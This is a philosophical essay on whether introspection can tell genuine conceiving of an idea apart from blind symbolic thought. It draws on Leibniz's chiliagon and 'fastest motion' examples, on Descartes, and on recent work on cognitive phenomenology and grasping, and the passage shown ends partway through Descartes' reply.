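# Can introspection tell genuine conceiving of an idea apart from mere symbolic manipulation of words?

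## What the question asks

A chiliagon is a polygon with a thousand equal sides. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used it to ask what happens in the mind when we think about something we cannot picture. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, in a 2004 translation) that when he thinks about a chiliagon, he does not always think about what a side is, what equality is, or what a thousand is. He uses the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" in place of those thoughts. The words' meanings appear to him only dimly, but he remembers that he knows them and decides that he need not spell them out just then.

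Leibniz called thinking with words or other signs in place of ideas "blind" or "symbolic", and he found it almost everywhere. It is usually harmless, but sometimes a person puts words together grammatically and thinks they express an idea when they describe something that could not exist. The question is whether people can tell by introspection when they have an idea and when they are only handling the signs for one. How much a sincere "I understand" counts as evidence of understanding depends on the answer.

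### Pictures, ideas and words

René Descartes had used the same figure, the thousand-sided chiliagon, for a different purpose some forty years earlier. In *Meditation 6* of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, in a 1996 edition), he compares it with a triangle. When he imagines a triangle, he understands that it is a figure with three sides and also sees the three lines with his mind's eye. He understands what a chiliagon is just as well, but he does not see its thousand sides. He may picture some blurred, many-sided shape, but it is no different from the one he would picture for a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides, and it does not help him work out how a chiliagon differs from other polygons. So the picture is not what makes his thought a thought about chiliagons.

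Leibniz agreed that we cannot picture a thousand-sided figure distinctly. He returned to the example in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue that responds to John Locke's views. Locke's spokesman objects that nobody has a precise idea of such a figure, since nobody could tell it from one with 999 sides. Leibniz answers that this confuses the idea with the image. Someone who has counted the sides knows the figure's nature and can prove truths about it, even though they still can't tell the two figures apart by eye. Conversely, a builder who knows little geometry may tell a nine-sided shape from a ten-sided one at a glance, while a great geometer has to count.

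Descartes and Leibniz disagree only about what remains once the mental image is gone. Descartes thinks it is an act of pure understanding, while Leibniz thinks it is usually words.

To state that disagreement properly, we need to define several terms. *Conceiving* is having an idea or a situation in mind with understanding. (One English version of the *Meditations on First Philosophy* uses "conceive" for Descartes' Latin verb *intelligo*, "I understand".) *Imagining*, in Descartes' narrow sense, adds something like a sensory picture. Philosophers today often use the word more loosely. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Imagination* (2011, revised 2026) distinguishes imagining with mental images from imagining as an attitude, in which a person treats a proposition as fictional. It also describes an ongoing dispute over whether the attitude ever occurs without images. Neil Van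 Leeuwen thinks it does, because a reader of Tolkien can imagine that elves live for ever, which would take too long to picture. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson argues that images distinguish imagining from conceiving and supposing. Descartes' narrow sense is more useful for the chiliagon because it separates whether a picture is present from whether the thinker understands.

*Supposing* requires less of the thinker than either. To suppose something is to accept it for the sake of argument and reason about what follows. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that such a number exists, then adds 1 to get a larger one, which contradicts the supposition. Nobody takes the supposition as a sign that the mathematician has such a number in mind.

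The *content* of a thought or sentence is what it represents, and having content is what allows it to be true or false. *Grasp* is the understanding of a concept or proposition that goes beyond accepting or repeating it. Suppose one pupil accepts from a teacher that the interior angles of a chiliagon, a 1,000-sided polygon, add up to 179,640 degrees. Another pupil sees that straight cuts from one corner divide the polygon into 998 triangles, two fewer than it has sides, and that 180 degrees for each triangle gives the total. Both can write down the same true sentence, but only the second has much grasp of why it is true. *Introspection* is a way of learning about one's own present mental states that other people cannot use to learn about those states. The teacher can test both pupils with a new problem, but only the pupils themselves can use introspection to try to tell whether they understand.

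Leibniz graded how well a person grasps a notion. A notion is clear if it lets the person recognise the thing. It is distinct if the person can also list the marks that set the thing apart, as an assayer can list gold's weight, its colour and the acid that dissolves it. It is adequate if the person can do the same for each of those marks, and so on down to notions that have no parts. (The 2004 translation uses "vivid" and "clear" where most English versions use "clear" and "distinct".) Even someone with a complete analysis of a notion may be unable to hold all of its parts in view together, and then has to think symbolically, using words in place of some of them. Leibniz called knowledge *intuitive* to the extent that the thinker does hold all the parts in view. He doubted whether people have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought their knowledge of numbers comes close.

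It follows that symbolic thought is no sign of ignorance and that "having an idea" is ambiguous. In the 1684 essay, Leibniz says that people have ideas in their minds only when they think intuitively, so a geometer may lack the idea of a chiliagon in the middle of a proof about chiliagons. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he uses "idea" for the soul's standing ability to represent a thing, which persists while the person is thinking of something else, so the same geometer has the idea even while asleep. A person who introspects to find out whether they have an idea might be looking for intuitive thought or for this ability. It is far from obvious that the two would show up in the same way, or that an ability would show up at all.

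### Three questions that run together

People discussing conceiving can easily confuse three questions: whether a thinker grasps an idea, whether the thing thought of is possible, and whether the thinker can know by introspection that they grasp the idea. These questions can have different answers.

Whether someone grasps a description is a different question from whether the thing described is possible. Uriah Kriegel observes in *Imagination, Modal Knowledge, and Modal Understanding* that mastering the concepts of a square, a circle and possibility is enough to justify someone in believing that a square circle is not possible. Such a person rejects the square circle because they understand the description. A child who recites the definition of a chiliagon without knowing what a polygon is has described a possible figure but grasped very little. Leibniz would have objected to the square circle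 example. He held that nobody can have an idea of something impossible, so a person faced with "square circle" understands the words but has no idea to go with them. If he is right, impossibility can serve as a test, because anyone who seemed to have an idea of something that proves impossible certainly did not have one.

He kept the two matters apart by distinguishing two kinds of definition. A *nominal* definition lists enough marks to tell a thing from other things. A *real* definition can be used to show that the thing is possible. Someone can have a complete nominal definition and use it correctly for years without having a real one.

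A person can also grasp an idea without knowing it, or believe they grasp it when they don't. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, a distinction that the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Understanding* (2021) credits with reviving work on the topic. Carl Hempel had earlier noted that a poor explanation can leave the person who asked for it quite satisfied. The entry's example of the feeling without the understanding is the conspiracy theorist, who has a rich sense of how everything fits together. These writers mostly have in mind the understanding of events and natural processes, so the point applies to ideas like the chiliagon only by analogy. For instance, one student might leave a lecture on polygons sure of being lost and then solve every problem on the sheet, while another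 who followed each sentence with a pleasant sense of recognition cannot start the first problem.

The two questions people confuse most often are whether something is possible and whether they can know from within that they grasp its description, perhaps because "I can conceive of it" sounds like a report on both. For some 350 years, mathematicians working on Fermat's Last Theorem understood what it would be for three positive whole numbers to satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ with an exponent *n* greater than 2. If anybody ever knows from within that they grasp a description, they did. But they didn't know whether some exponent allowed such numbers until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that none does, and examining their own understanding would not have settled it. People can also know that something is possible without knowing how well they grasp it. Leibniz remarks that people know quicksilver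 to be possible because they have come across it. They don't learn from seeing it how well they grasp what a liquid metal is.

Descartes' account joins all three. A mind that perceives an idea clearly and distinctly knows that it is doing so, and can rely on the thing being possible. This makes the position strong but also vulnerable, because an impossible description that somebody sincerely took for an idea would challenge more than one of its claims.

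### Why gibberish is no test

People's ability to recognize gibberish is no evidence that they can detect missing ideas by introspection. Lucia Oliveri (2021) explains why in *Conceivability Errors and the Role of Imagination in Symbolization*, a study of Leibniz's argument with Descartes. Her example is "greenly fastly blue". No competent speaker of English takes that string to stand for an idea, because it is ungrammatical. The speaker notices a fault in the sentence, which anyone who overheard it could also notice.

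People who know a language interpret a well-formed phrase without trying to, and they are inclined to assume that it refers to something possible. Francis Bacon had complained of this tendency earlier in the seventeenth century, giving the example of people who talk of "fortune" and come to believe that it exists and governs their lives. Oliveri calls it a *conceivability error* when a person thinks they are conceiving an idea but the well-formed words describe something impossible. A phrase can produce this error only if it describes an impossibility and a rational speaker's spontaneous reaction is that it corresponds to a possible idea.

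The second condition is easy to meet, but the first is not. "Square circle" is grammatical, but its contradiction is so obvious that hardly anyone is fooled. A better example, which Oliveri takes from Leibniz, is "the number of all numbers", which sounds no stranger than "the number of all the planets". Leibniz thought such a number impossible. Every whole number has a double, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, and he held that a whole must be greater than its part.

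Since Georg Cantor, mathematicians have given up that last premise for infinite collections, and they assign a size to the collection of whole numbers. They still run into a contradiction if they count infinite numbers as numbers too and try to assign a number to all of them. The judgment of whether the phrase describes something possible has therefore changed with the mathematics and with what "number" covers, while the phrase still reads just as smoothly. That is some reason to doubt that its smoothness ever indicated possibility.

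The example comes from mathematics because Descartes thought the mind was most reliable there, so a mathematical mistake about whether one has an idea counts for more. Confusion about fortune would not have troubled him, since he never claimed that people perceive everything clearly.

Symbolic thought is still a legitimate way to reason, and algebra consists almost entirely of it. A pupil who knows that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *a*² − *b*² can multiply 1,003 by 997 by subtracting 9 from a million, without needing to think about a thousand of anything. The procedure works because the rules for the signs hold true of the numbers they stand for. Leibniz admired such procedures. He held that a correct calculation is an argument in proper form, and that a person who follows the rules of form and uses only premises already proved or openly assumed will easily avoid deceptive ideas. Descartes had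 written that whenever he says something and understands what he is saying, he certainly has an idea of what the words signify. Leibniz called that kind of claim false or at least ambiguous, since people have understanding "of a sort" even when they think blindly.

Symbolic thought does require trust. The thinker proceeds, in Leibniz's phrase, "knowing or believing" that the explanation is available on demand. The difficulty is that a thinker can believe this without knowing it, and sometimes the explanation is not available. Leibniz describes in the *New Essays* how this happens. A word may have no idea attached to it. It may have an idea with one part left blank, so that only the name fills the gap. Or it may shift between several ideas in the course of a single argument. He compares the resulting mistakes to errors in arithmetic by someone who writes so badly that a 2 could be a 7. That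 person can go back over the page and find the faulty numeral. The dispute is over whether a thinker can similarly catch the fault by introspection, before anyone asks for the explanation and finds it missing.

Philosophers have given three main answers. The first is that introspection can tell conceiving an idea from manipulating words, because having an idea in mind is a conscious state with its own character, which an attentive thinker can recognise. The second is that it cannot, because perceiving an idea and merely having well-formed words for it are indistinguishable to introspection. Oliveri reads Leibniz as holding this view. The third is that understanding something is an ability to explain it, apply it and go on correctly from it, and introspection cannot find understanding because an ability is not a conscious episode.

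## The case that grasping an idea can be felt

Descartes gave the most ambitious version of the view that people can recognise their own understanding from within. Since the 1990s, philosophers have mostly defended a narrower claim, that there is something it is like to understand. They have better arguments for this claim than he had for his, but it may not be enough to settle whether introspection can tell understanding from mere manipulation of words.

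### What Descartes claimed

In a passage that Oliveri quotes, Descartes calls a perception clear when it is "present and accessible to an attentive mind", just as we see a thing clearly when it is in front of us and strikes the eye strongly enough. He calls it distinct if it is also so sharply separated from every other perception that it contains only what is clear. A bad toothache is clear but often not distinct, because the sufferer confuses the pain with a vague opinion about what is wrong with the tooth. Descartes uses the two words to describe how an idea appears to an attentive mind, whereas Leibniz used them to describe what a person can do with a notion, such as recognising gold or listing its marks.

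Descartes also defined an idea as something of which the thinker is immediately aware. His claim that understanding one's words guarantees having an idea rests on this definition. A person who says "triangle" and understands it perceives something other than the word, which need not be a picture.

Oliveri divides this position, which she calls transparency, into three claims. The first, the priority of ideas, is that people understand a word or an image because they perceive the idea it expresses. The second, pure intellection, is that a mind perceiving clearly and distinctly knows that it is doing so. The third, epistemic warrant, is that such a mind can trust that what it is thinking of is possible. So a geometer understands "triangle" by perceiving the idea, knows that the perception is clear, and can trust that triangles are possible. Pure intellection is the claim about introspection,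 and priority is the reason for believing it. If the mind perceives the idea directly, there is no sign in between that it could mistake for the idea. Oliveri presents this position as Leibniz's reading of Descartes, and she notes that some scholars doubt Descartes held the first claim.

Descartes did not think all of mental life is transparent in this way. Someone can be conscious of seeing a mermaid without knowing that they are dreaming. But he held that whatever is evident to the intellect is true even in a dream, so a dreamer who sees that 3 + 2 = 5 is not mistaken. He blamed error on the will, which we use to affirm things that the intellect has not clearly perceived. When we do perceive something clearly and distinctly, we cannot help assenting to it.

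This gives the thinker a rule, which is to suspend judgement until assent becomes irresistible. Descartes considers the objection that he had once been certain of many things he later found to be false, and answers that he had never perceived them clearly and distinctly. The answer is consistent, but he can give it only after the mistake has come to light. To tell at the time whether a perception is clear and distinct, a thinker can rely only on attention and the inability to doubt, and people who turn out to be wrong have often had both.

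### Two people listening to the news

Modern defenders begin with an observation that does not depend on Descartes' theory of ideas. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and the obvious explanation is that Jacques understands what he hears. Strawson concludes that there is an experience of understanding. G. E. Moore had drawn a similar contrast earlier in the century, saying that when we hear a sentence we understand, something happens in consciousness besides hearing the words, and that it differs from one meaning to another.

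Philosophers call what Strawson and Moore describe *cognitive phenomenology*. Phenomenal character is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as tasting lemon or having a headache. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, proponents hold that thinking has its own phenomenal character, which cannot be reduced to the sensory kind.

The example of Jacques and Jack listening to the news shows that understanding a language changes one's experience, but it leaves open whether the change is sensory. Jacques hears where one word stops and the next begins, while Jack hears a continuous stream, so they differ in what they hear as well as in what they understand. Jacques may also picture the minister who has resigned, or feel alarmed. Philosophers have a similar dispute about birdwatching. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tend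 to agree that an expert and a novice can have different experiences of the same bird in the same light, but they disagree about how the expert's knowledge makes the difference.

Some defenders think they don't need such examples. The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017) offers a choice between accepting cognitive phenomenology and denying that there is any conscious thought. If every conscious state feels like something, and some thoughts are conscious, then those thoughts feel like something. But an opponent can accept this and say that the feeling comes entirely from the words and images that accompany the thought.

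### Knowing which thought one is having

In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt (2004) aimed to rule out that reply. He observed that many philosophers had endorsed cognitive phenomenology but few had argued for it. His argument has two premises.

The first premise is that people can identify their own conscious thoughts immediately. If it occurs to you that snow is cold, you don't have to watch your behaviour or draw an inference to know that the thought was about snow. Pitt allows exceptions when a person is confused or not paying attention.

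The second premise is that nobody could do this unless each kind of thought had a phenomenal character that met three conditions. It must be unlike that of any sight, sound or feeling, or people could not tell thoughts from sensations. It must differ from one thought to another, or they could not tell the thought that snow is cold from the thought that grass is green. And it must give the thought its content, or they could not tell from the experience which thought it was. Pitt concludes that every conscious thought has such a character. He compares identifying a thought with seeing that the animal on the lawn is a dog. You must first pick out the animal by how it looks, and he thinks you can identify a thought only if it, too, appears to you in some way.

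One objection to the first premise comes from externalism, the theory that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose the lakes on another planet hold a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. On this theory, the planet's inhabitants would not be thinking about water, even if everything seemed the same to them as it does to us. It seems people would then have to investigate their surroundings to find out what they were thinking. Pitt, who rejects externalism, points out that many externalists deny this. They say the thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought it reports, so whatever fixes the content of one fixes the content of the other. This makes the report true, but it would be just as true for someone who barely understood what water was. Other philosophers hold that people infer what they are thinking. Pitt replies that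 people would have to know which thoughts they were inferring it from, which would take another inference, and so on endlessly.

The second premise is more doubtful. Perhaps the brain works so that whenever people think that snow is cold, they come to believe that they are thinking it. They would then know their thoughts at once and without inference, even if there were nothing it was like to think them. Pitt answers that this would not be identifying a thought. If a nearby dog merely causes you to think "this is a dog", you have not seen that it is one. But the first premise must then mean that people know what they are thinking in the way they know a dog by sight, which is much less obvious than the fact that they usually know it without working it out.

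Other critics accept that people know their thoughts by what they experience, but say that this experience consists of inner speech, mental imagery or emotion. Eric Lormand argued that thinking that snow is white typically feels like nothing apart from the perceptions, bodily sensations, images and inner utterances that accompany it. If people know what they are thinking only from the words in their heads, they have the same introspective evidence whether or not an idea goes with the words.

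Pitt asks us to imagine a three-year-old, or someone who speaks only Hindi, replaying the English sentence "muons and neutrinos are leptons" in her head. She has the inner speech without the thought. So being aware of a sentence is different from being aware of a thought, and the critic has to add that the thinker also knows what the sentence means. But Pitt says that knowing that "snow is cold" means that snow is cold already requires thinking that snow is cold, and we still need to explain how the thinker identifies that thought.

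The critic can fall back on the view that inner speech is a sign of the thought, as brown, wrinkled skin is a sign that an apple is rotten. Pitt replies that a thought cannot appear in consciousness as something other than a thought, and that inner speech can occur without thinking. This reply is weaker. Brown skin is good evidence of rot even though some brown apples are sound, and inner speech could likewise be a good sign of thought for people who usually understand what they say to themselves. It would be unreliable only when they did not understand, which is when they would most need it.

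Pitt also tries to produce the experience in his readers. Many people cannot make sense of "The boat sailed down the river sank" until they learn that it is about a boat that someone sailed down the river. Reading the same words then becomes a different experience. A critic might say that the reader has only worked out the grammar, so Pitt offers a sentence whose grammar is plain from the start: "The rhodomontade of ululating funambulists is never idoneous." He expects readers to experience this sentence differently once they learn it means that the rant of howling tightrope walkers is never appropriate.

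Pitt argues that understanding a sentence feels like more than relief at no longer being puzzled, because some sentences are still hard to take in after the puzzle has gone. Readers who know exactly how "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled" works may still have to make an effort each time to grasp it. Pitt also objects to the suggestion that there is one general feeling of understanding, the same for every sentence. He doesn't see how anyone could separate such a feeling from understanding the particular sentence, and he adds that people couldn't use a feeling that was always the same to tell which thought they were having. He says less about whether the feeling could come from mental images, as when readers start to picture tightrope walkers.

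These examples make it plausible that people often notice when they come to understand something. But in each one the reader starts out stuck and knows it. Someone who reads "the number of all numbers" is not stuck, because the words are familiar and the grammar is easy. Pitt's examples don't rule out that reading this phrase is much like reading the tightrope sentence after someone has explained it.

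Pitt's full thesis is also stronger than this discussion requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* counts him among the relatively few philosophers who think that mental states represent things only through their phenomenal character. It also notes the worry that there may be too little phenomenal character to account for everything that mental states represent. People still have beliefs, for instance, while they are asleep or thinking of something else. In *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, Pitt (2011) still held that thought differs from seeing and hearing as much as those differ from each other. Someone could reject all of these claims and still accept that understanding is sometimes an experience.

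### Grasping what one already believes

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) discusses people who believe something for years before they grasp it. One of his examples is Jane, who has smoked for more than fifteen years. She has heard all about the dangers from government campaigns and believes what she has heard. Then a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits for good. She has learned nothing new about the risks of smoking. Bourget thinks she quits because she now grasps what she had only believed before.

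Another explanation is that the news upset her. Bourget agrees that emotion can change behaviour directly, but he thinks that a better grasp of the facts often comes first. He gives the example of charity appeals, in which a photograph of one hungry person moves donors more than the statistic that millions are dying. The emotional response itself needs explaining, since the statistic ought to produce a stronger one. Bourget finds it implausible that people are just inconsistent, but readers who find this plausible will be less persuaded by the example.

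His example of a proof is closer to Leibniz's concerns. Someone you trust has told you that the conclusion follows, and you have checked every step, but you still don't see how it follows. After going through the steps many times, you finally see it. Before then, you were handling the signs correctly without grasping what they established together, and you were aware that something was missing. The example therefore somewhat supports the view that introspection can detect symbolic thought, at least when the thinker is looking for something more.

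The third example is the size of the Sun, whose volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's. A pupil can easily learn the figure and still have little idea of how much bigger that is. Picturing a basketball next to an apple seed helps, because their volumes have about the same ratio.

On Bourget's theory, grasping a proposition at a given moment is having a phenomenal experience with that proposition as its content. Someone who grasps a proposition while asleep is disposed to have the experience when it is needed. On this view, Jane becomes conscious of the danger of smoking when her colleague falls ill, the student of the proof becomes conscious of the link between premises and conclusion, and the basketball and seed provide an experience of roughly the right difference in size. Bourget prefers this theory to the main alternative, that grasping is the ability to draw the right inferences.

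On this theory, people grasp less than they think. The Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and Bourget can calculate with that number. But he says that the same things would have gone through his mind if the numeral had stood for a number ten times as large. He also notes that 7 × 100 = 700 is easy to see, but the same equation in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is not. He argues that the two would be equally obvious if we had the numbers themselves in mind. He concludes that with large numbers we mostly grasp symbols and the rules for using them, which is very close to what Leibniz said about the chiliagon.

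In 2015 Bourget thought that nobody could partly grasp a proposition at a given moment. On that view, someone who seemed to half grasp the Sun's size fully grasped a vaguer proposition. Bourget's later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, allows for partial grasp. How far a person grasps a proposition depends on how many of its parts they experience, and how closely. The experiences must also help make up the thought rather than just occur alongside it.

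The chapter also gives an example whose subject matter can't be pictured. Philosophers say that facts of one kind *supervene* on facts of another kind if the first can never differ without a difference in the second. Sue, a student, can recite this definition, but when her teacher asks whether the existence of a god who could not have failed to exist would supervene on the number of stars, she can't work it out. Years later she sees that it would, because the existence of such a god never varies and so can never vary without a change in the stars. According to Bourget, Sue experiences the logical structure of the claim, not a god or the stars, and she does so largely by talking it through to herself. This is a believable account of how people follow abstract arguments, but it also means that the experience of grasping can be mainly an experience of the form of words, which descriptions of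 impossible things also have.

### Matching a thought with an experience

McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees with Bourget that grasping depends on experience but thinks he has left something out. In one of her examples, a person has learned all about agave plants from books without pictures. This expert can tell you that Parry's agave has wider, stouter leaves than *Agave tequilana*, but she cannot picture the difference or say which plant is which when she sees them both. The expert has the right beliefs and is looking at the right plants, but she does not connect them.

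Another example adapts Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. In the usual version, she walks out, sees a ripe tomato and discovers what red is like. In McSweeney's version, the colours overwhelm and frighten her so much that it doesn't occur to her that this is the red she has read about. She sees red without grasping that tomatoes are red.

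McSweeney finds the missing element in the work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Suppose a friend tells you that your car's bonnet is scratched. You can think about the scratch without seeing or imagining it, and Husserl would call such a thought empty. Then you go outside, see the scratch, and recognise it as the thing you had been thinking about. Husserl called this matching of a thought with what perception or imagination presents *fulfilment*. For McSweeney it has three parts: the empty thought, the experience that presents its object, and a further mental act that matches the two. That act is more like perceiving than like forming another belief. The agave expert and the overwhelmed Mary have the thought and the experience, but they do not match them.

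Bourget's later chapter narrows this disagreement. On his revised theory, the book-taught expert also fails to grasp her thought about the leaves, because her experience of them is not part of that thought. The remaining dispute is whether grasping takes a separate act of matching or whether the experience can simply be part of the thought.

McSweeney thinks one act of fulfilment rarely gives a complete grasp. With each hike in the Rockies, a person better grasps how exposed the mountains are above the tree line. To grasp this fully, the hiker would have to experience it in every way it could be true, which nobody can do. Fulfilment can also draw on models, imagination and even dreams. This account suits plants and mountains better than mathematics. McSweeney mentions students who accept that some infinite sets are too large to pair off with the whole numbers, and who begin to grasp this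 when they see Georg Cantor's proof. But it is harder to say what the proof presents to them. Nobody can picture a chiliagon distinctly, so on this theory most people probably grasp it only in part, perhaps with help from a drawing with fewer sides.

### Having a grasp and judging that one has it

Even if one of these theories is right and grasping an idea is an experience, judging "I am now grasping this" is a further mental act, and the judgement could be false. To tell conceiving from merely handling words, people need an experience that occurs only when they grasp something, and they need to be good at noticing when it is absent.

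McSweeney allows that someone can improve her grasp of a fact without having reason to believe that she has. In her example, Mary is still in her black-and-white room and dreams of a red tomato. Mary takes the colour in the dream for the one she has read about, and she happens to be right. This improves her grasp of the fact that some tomatoes are red, but she has no reason to think so. If the tomato in the dream had been green, she could have made the same match just as confidently. McSweeney adds that fulfilment goes on constantly and that people only occasionally notice it.

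Bourget is even more cautious. He separates grasping from the general feeling of understanding in "aha" moments, and he accepts that the feeling can occur without the grasp. How often it does is a matter for experiments. He also thinks that people may fail to notice many of their experiences of grasping, because noticing and reporting an experience takes memory, language and attention that are usually needed for other things. They can also misdescribe the ones they do notice. For example, Jane would say that she grasped how bad smoking was for her, but Bourget suggests that "smoking" may be too abstract to enter into an experience, in which case what she grasped may have been something like the badness of repeatedly inhaling grey stuff.

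Strawson's example of the two listeners shows at most that understanding affects experience. Of the philosophers discussed here, only Descartes claims everything the first answer requires, and he also claims that genuinely conceiving something guarantees that it is possible.

Pitt comes closest to him. He argues that a conscious state cannot appear to be other than it is, since an after-image that looks orange is orange. He also says that attending to a thought can give a person a conclusive reason to believe that it is the thought it is. Yet he denies that this makes people infallible, because their beliefs about how a state appears can still be wrong. His argument also explains only how someone who really is having a thought, such as that snow is cold, can know it. A person who runs through a fluent sentence without conceiving the idea it expresses has no such thought to attend to, but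 may still believe that they are thinking what the sentence means, and Pitt's argument does not guarantee that they would notice the mistake.

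## Leibniz's case that it cannot be told from within

Leibniz thought that people often use a phrase fluently and wrongly believe they have the idea it expresses. Between 1675 and 1684 he developed this observation into an argument against Descartes. On Oliveri's reading, the argument shows that nobody can tell by introspection whether they are perceiving an idea or only handling words. Leibniz's examples may not support so strong a conclusion.

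### Remembering that one understood

In his 1684 essay, Leibniz ranks obscure notions below clear, distinct and adequate ones. His example of an obscure notion is that of a flower he once saw but cannot recall well enough to pick out from others nearby. Knowledge is clear but confused when a person can recognise a thing but cannot say how. Painters, for example, can tell good work from bad, but often they can say only that the bad picture lacks a certain something. An assayer who can list the marks of gold has distinct knowledge of it, which ranks higher.

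These grades depend on what a person could do if asked, but the last division, between symbolic and intuitive knowledge, depends on what the person has in mind while thinking. Leibniz called knowledge perfect only if it is both adequate and intuitive, so an expert can have adequate knowledge and still be thinking blindly.

Leibniz believed that people could not avoid relying on symbols. *Matemática, filosofía y pensamiento simbólico en Leibniz* (Viñuela Villa, 2019) quotes his remark that nobody could calculate with large numbers without names or numerals, because they would have to imagine every unit separately. To do this for a trillion, he said, a person would need to live as long as Methuselah, and would forget the first units along the way.

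People use signs and trust that they know what the signs mean. In the translation that Oliveri quotes, Leibniz says that we understand each word "after a fashion" or remember having understood it earlier. In the middle of a proof, a person's only evidence that they understand a word may be the memory of having understood it, and that memory could be false. Even if it is accurate, it covers the words one at a time. Someone may have understood "fastest" and "motion" on many occasions without ever checking whether the two can be combined without contradiction.

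Leibniz also described a worse condition, which he called *psittacism*, from the Greek for parrot. Viñuela Villa explains it as the habit of repeating words without thinking about what they mean, sometimes because the speaker never learned their meaning. Leibniz found it in adults as well as children. But psittacism is not much of a problem for Descartes, who could say that such speakers were not paying attention. To challenge Descartes, Leibniz needed a phrase that even an attentive, well-educated person would wrongly think expressed an idea.

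### The fastest motion

Leibniz's favourite example was "the fastest motion". It sounds no odder than "the fastest horse", and most people would assume it describes something, even if they had no idea how fast the motion was.

Suppose that a wheel has a radius of 1 metre and that a nail on its rim has the fastest motion. If one of the spokes is extended beyond the rim to 1.1 metres from the centre, its end completes each turn in the same time as the nail but travels around a circle 10% larger. The end of the spoke therefore moves 10% faster than the nail, so the nail does not have the fastest motion. Because this is true however fast the wheel turns, Leibniz concluded that the fastest motion is impossible.

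Leibniz granted that we understand the phrase. We may also think we have an idea to go with it, but he said we don't, because nobody can have an idea of something impossible.

The contradiction was there before anyone drew the wheel, but people could repeat the phrase for years without noticing it. Oliveri points out that the words and the diagram differ in what they let a thinker notice. On her account, people discover the contradiction by expressing the notion another way, and looking harder at the supposed idea would not have helped.

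### The argument in steps

Oliveri's reconstruction, with its assumptions spelled out, runs as follows:

1. "The fastest motion" is a well-formed phrase, and a competent speaker who hears it spontaneously takes it to stand for a possible idea.
2. A thinker can therefore believe that they are perceiving this idea clearly and distinctly.
3. The fastest motion is impossible, and there are no ideas of impossible things. So the thinker is not perceiving an idea.
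4. If clear and distinct perception were transparent, so that a mind always knew when it was in that state, the thinker would notice either that they were not in it or that the thing was impossible.
5. The thinker notices neither. They must have mistaken the words for an idea.
6. So thinking with words alone can seem, from within, just like perceiving an idea.

In step 2, the thinker believes they perceive the idea *clearly and distinctly*, which is more than believing that the phrase makes sense. A follower of Descartes could reply that hardly anyone who hears "the fastest motion" would believe that much. Leibniz partly invites this reply when he complains in the 1684 essay that people who are "careless in judgment" take what is obscure and confused to be clear and distinct. This suggests that careful people would do better. But by care he meant analysing terms and checking proofs, not attending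 to one's own mental state.

Step 6 is about the thinker who is mistaken, so it does not follow that a thinker who really has an idea can't tell that they have it. Some drunk people are sure that they are sober, but this doesn't show that a sober person has no way of knowing that they are sober. To show that introspection never distinguishes the two states, Leibniz would have to show that a person with a real idea has nothing more to go on than a person with mere words.

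Leibniz had a reason to think so. Puryear (2021), in *Why Leibniz Should Have Agreed with Berkeley about Abstract Ideas*, explains that Leibniz believed mind and body always correspond exactly, so every abstract thought must go with something in the brain. Leibniz thought images of signs, such as letters and symbols, provide the link. People who look inward while thinking about something abstract will therefore always find signs, and finding them doesn't show whether they also have an idea. But defenders of a felt grasp, such as Pitt and Bourget, never denied that words accompany thought. They think understanding adds something to the words, which Leibniz's theory about mind and body doesn't rule out.

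Leibniz stated the stronger conclusion most directly in the *Discourse on Metaphysics*. He writes that when he says a thousand is ten times a hundred, he often doesn't stop to think what ten and a hundred are, because he supposes that he knows. He adds that this way of conceiving is the same whether or not the notion hides an impossibility. But this compares only two kinds of symbolic thought, one whose notion is possible and one whose notion is not. It gives no reason to think that *intuitive* thought would feel the same as either.

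### Did Leibniz show only that we misjudge possibility?

The wheel example also has a more modest reading. Perhaps people do have the fastest motion in mind and are mistaken only in thinking it possible. Introspection would then be right about what they are thinking and wrong only about whether such a thing could exist, which we might not expect introspection to reveal. Similarly, mathematicians understood Fermat's equation for centuries without knowing whether it had a solution.

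Oliveri grants that Leibniz's text at first suggests this reading, since he says that people overlook a contradiction in a complex notion. She rejects it because she thinks he is attacking the claim that a mind knows when it is perceiving clearly and distinctly. His early examples support her. In 1675 he used "the number of all numbers", which belongs to mathematics, where Descartes thought the mind could perceive clearly and distinctly. If Leibniz had wanted to show only that people judge possibility poorly, he could have used almost any hidden contradiction.

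Descartes' own system also makes it hard to limit the conclusion as the modest reading does. He held that people who perceive an idea directly, and know that they do, can trust that the thing is possible. If they are wrong about the possibility, then either they did not perceive the idea or they did not know whether they were perceiving it. Descartes therefore cannot give up the claim about possibility and keep the other two. A present-day philosopher can easily do so if they never thought that grasping a description guarantees that the thing described is possible.

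The stronger reading also assumes that there are no ideas of impossible things. Many philosophers now dispute this, and Leibniz himself was inconsistent about it. In one essay, he says that we cannot have an idea of something impossible, but he also calls an idea false "when it includes a contradiction", which suggests that there are contradictory ideas. If there are, a person who thinks of the fastest motion has a false idea of it and is right to report having an idea. The wheel example then supports only the modest reading.

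### Descartes' reply

Descartes blamed error on the will, so he could answer that nothing has gone wrong with the intellect. On this account, a person hears "the fastest motion", understands the words, assumes that an idea matches them, and judges too quickly that such a motion is possible. They were free to suspend judgement and should have done so.

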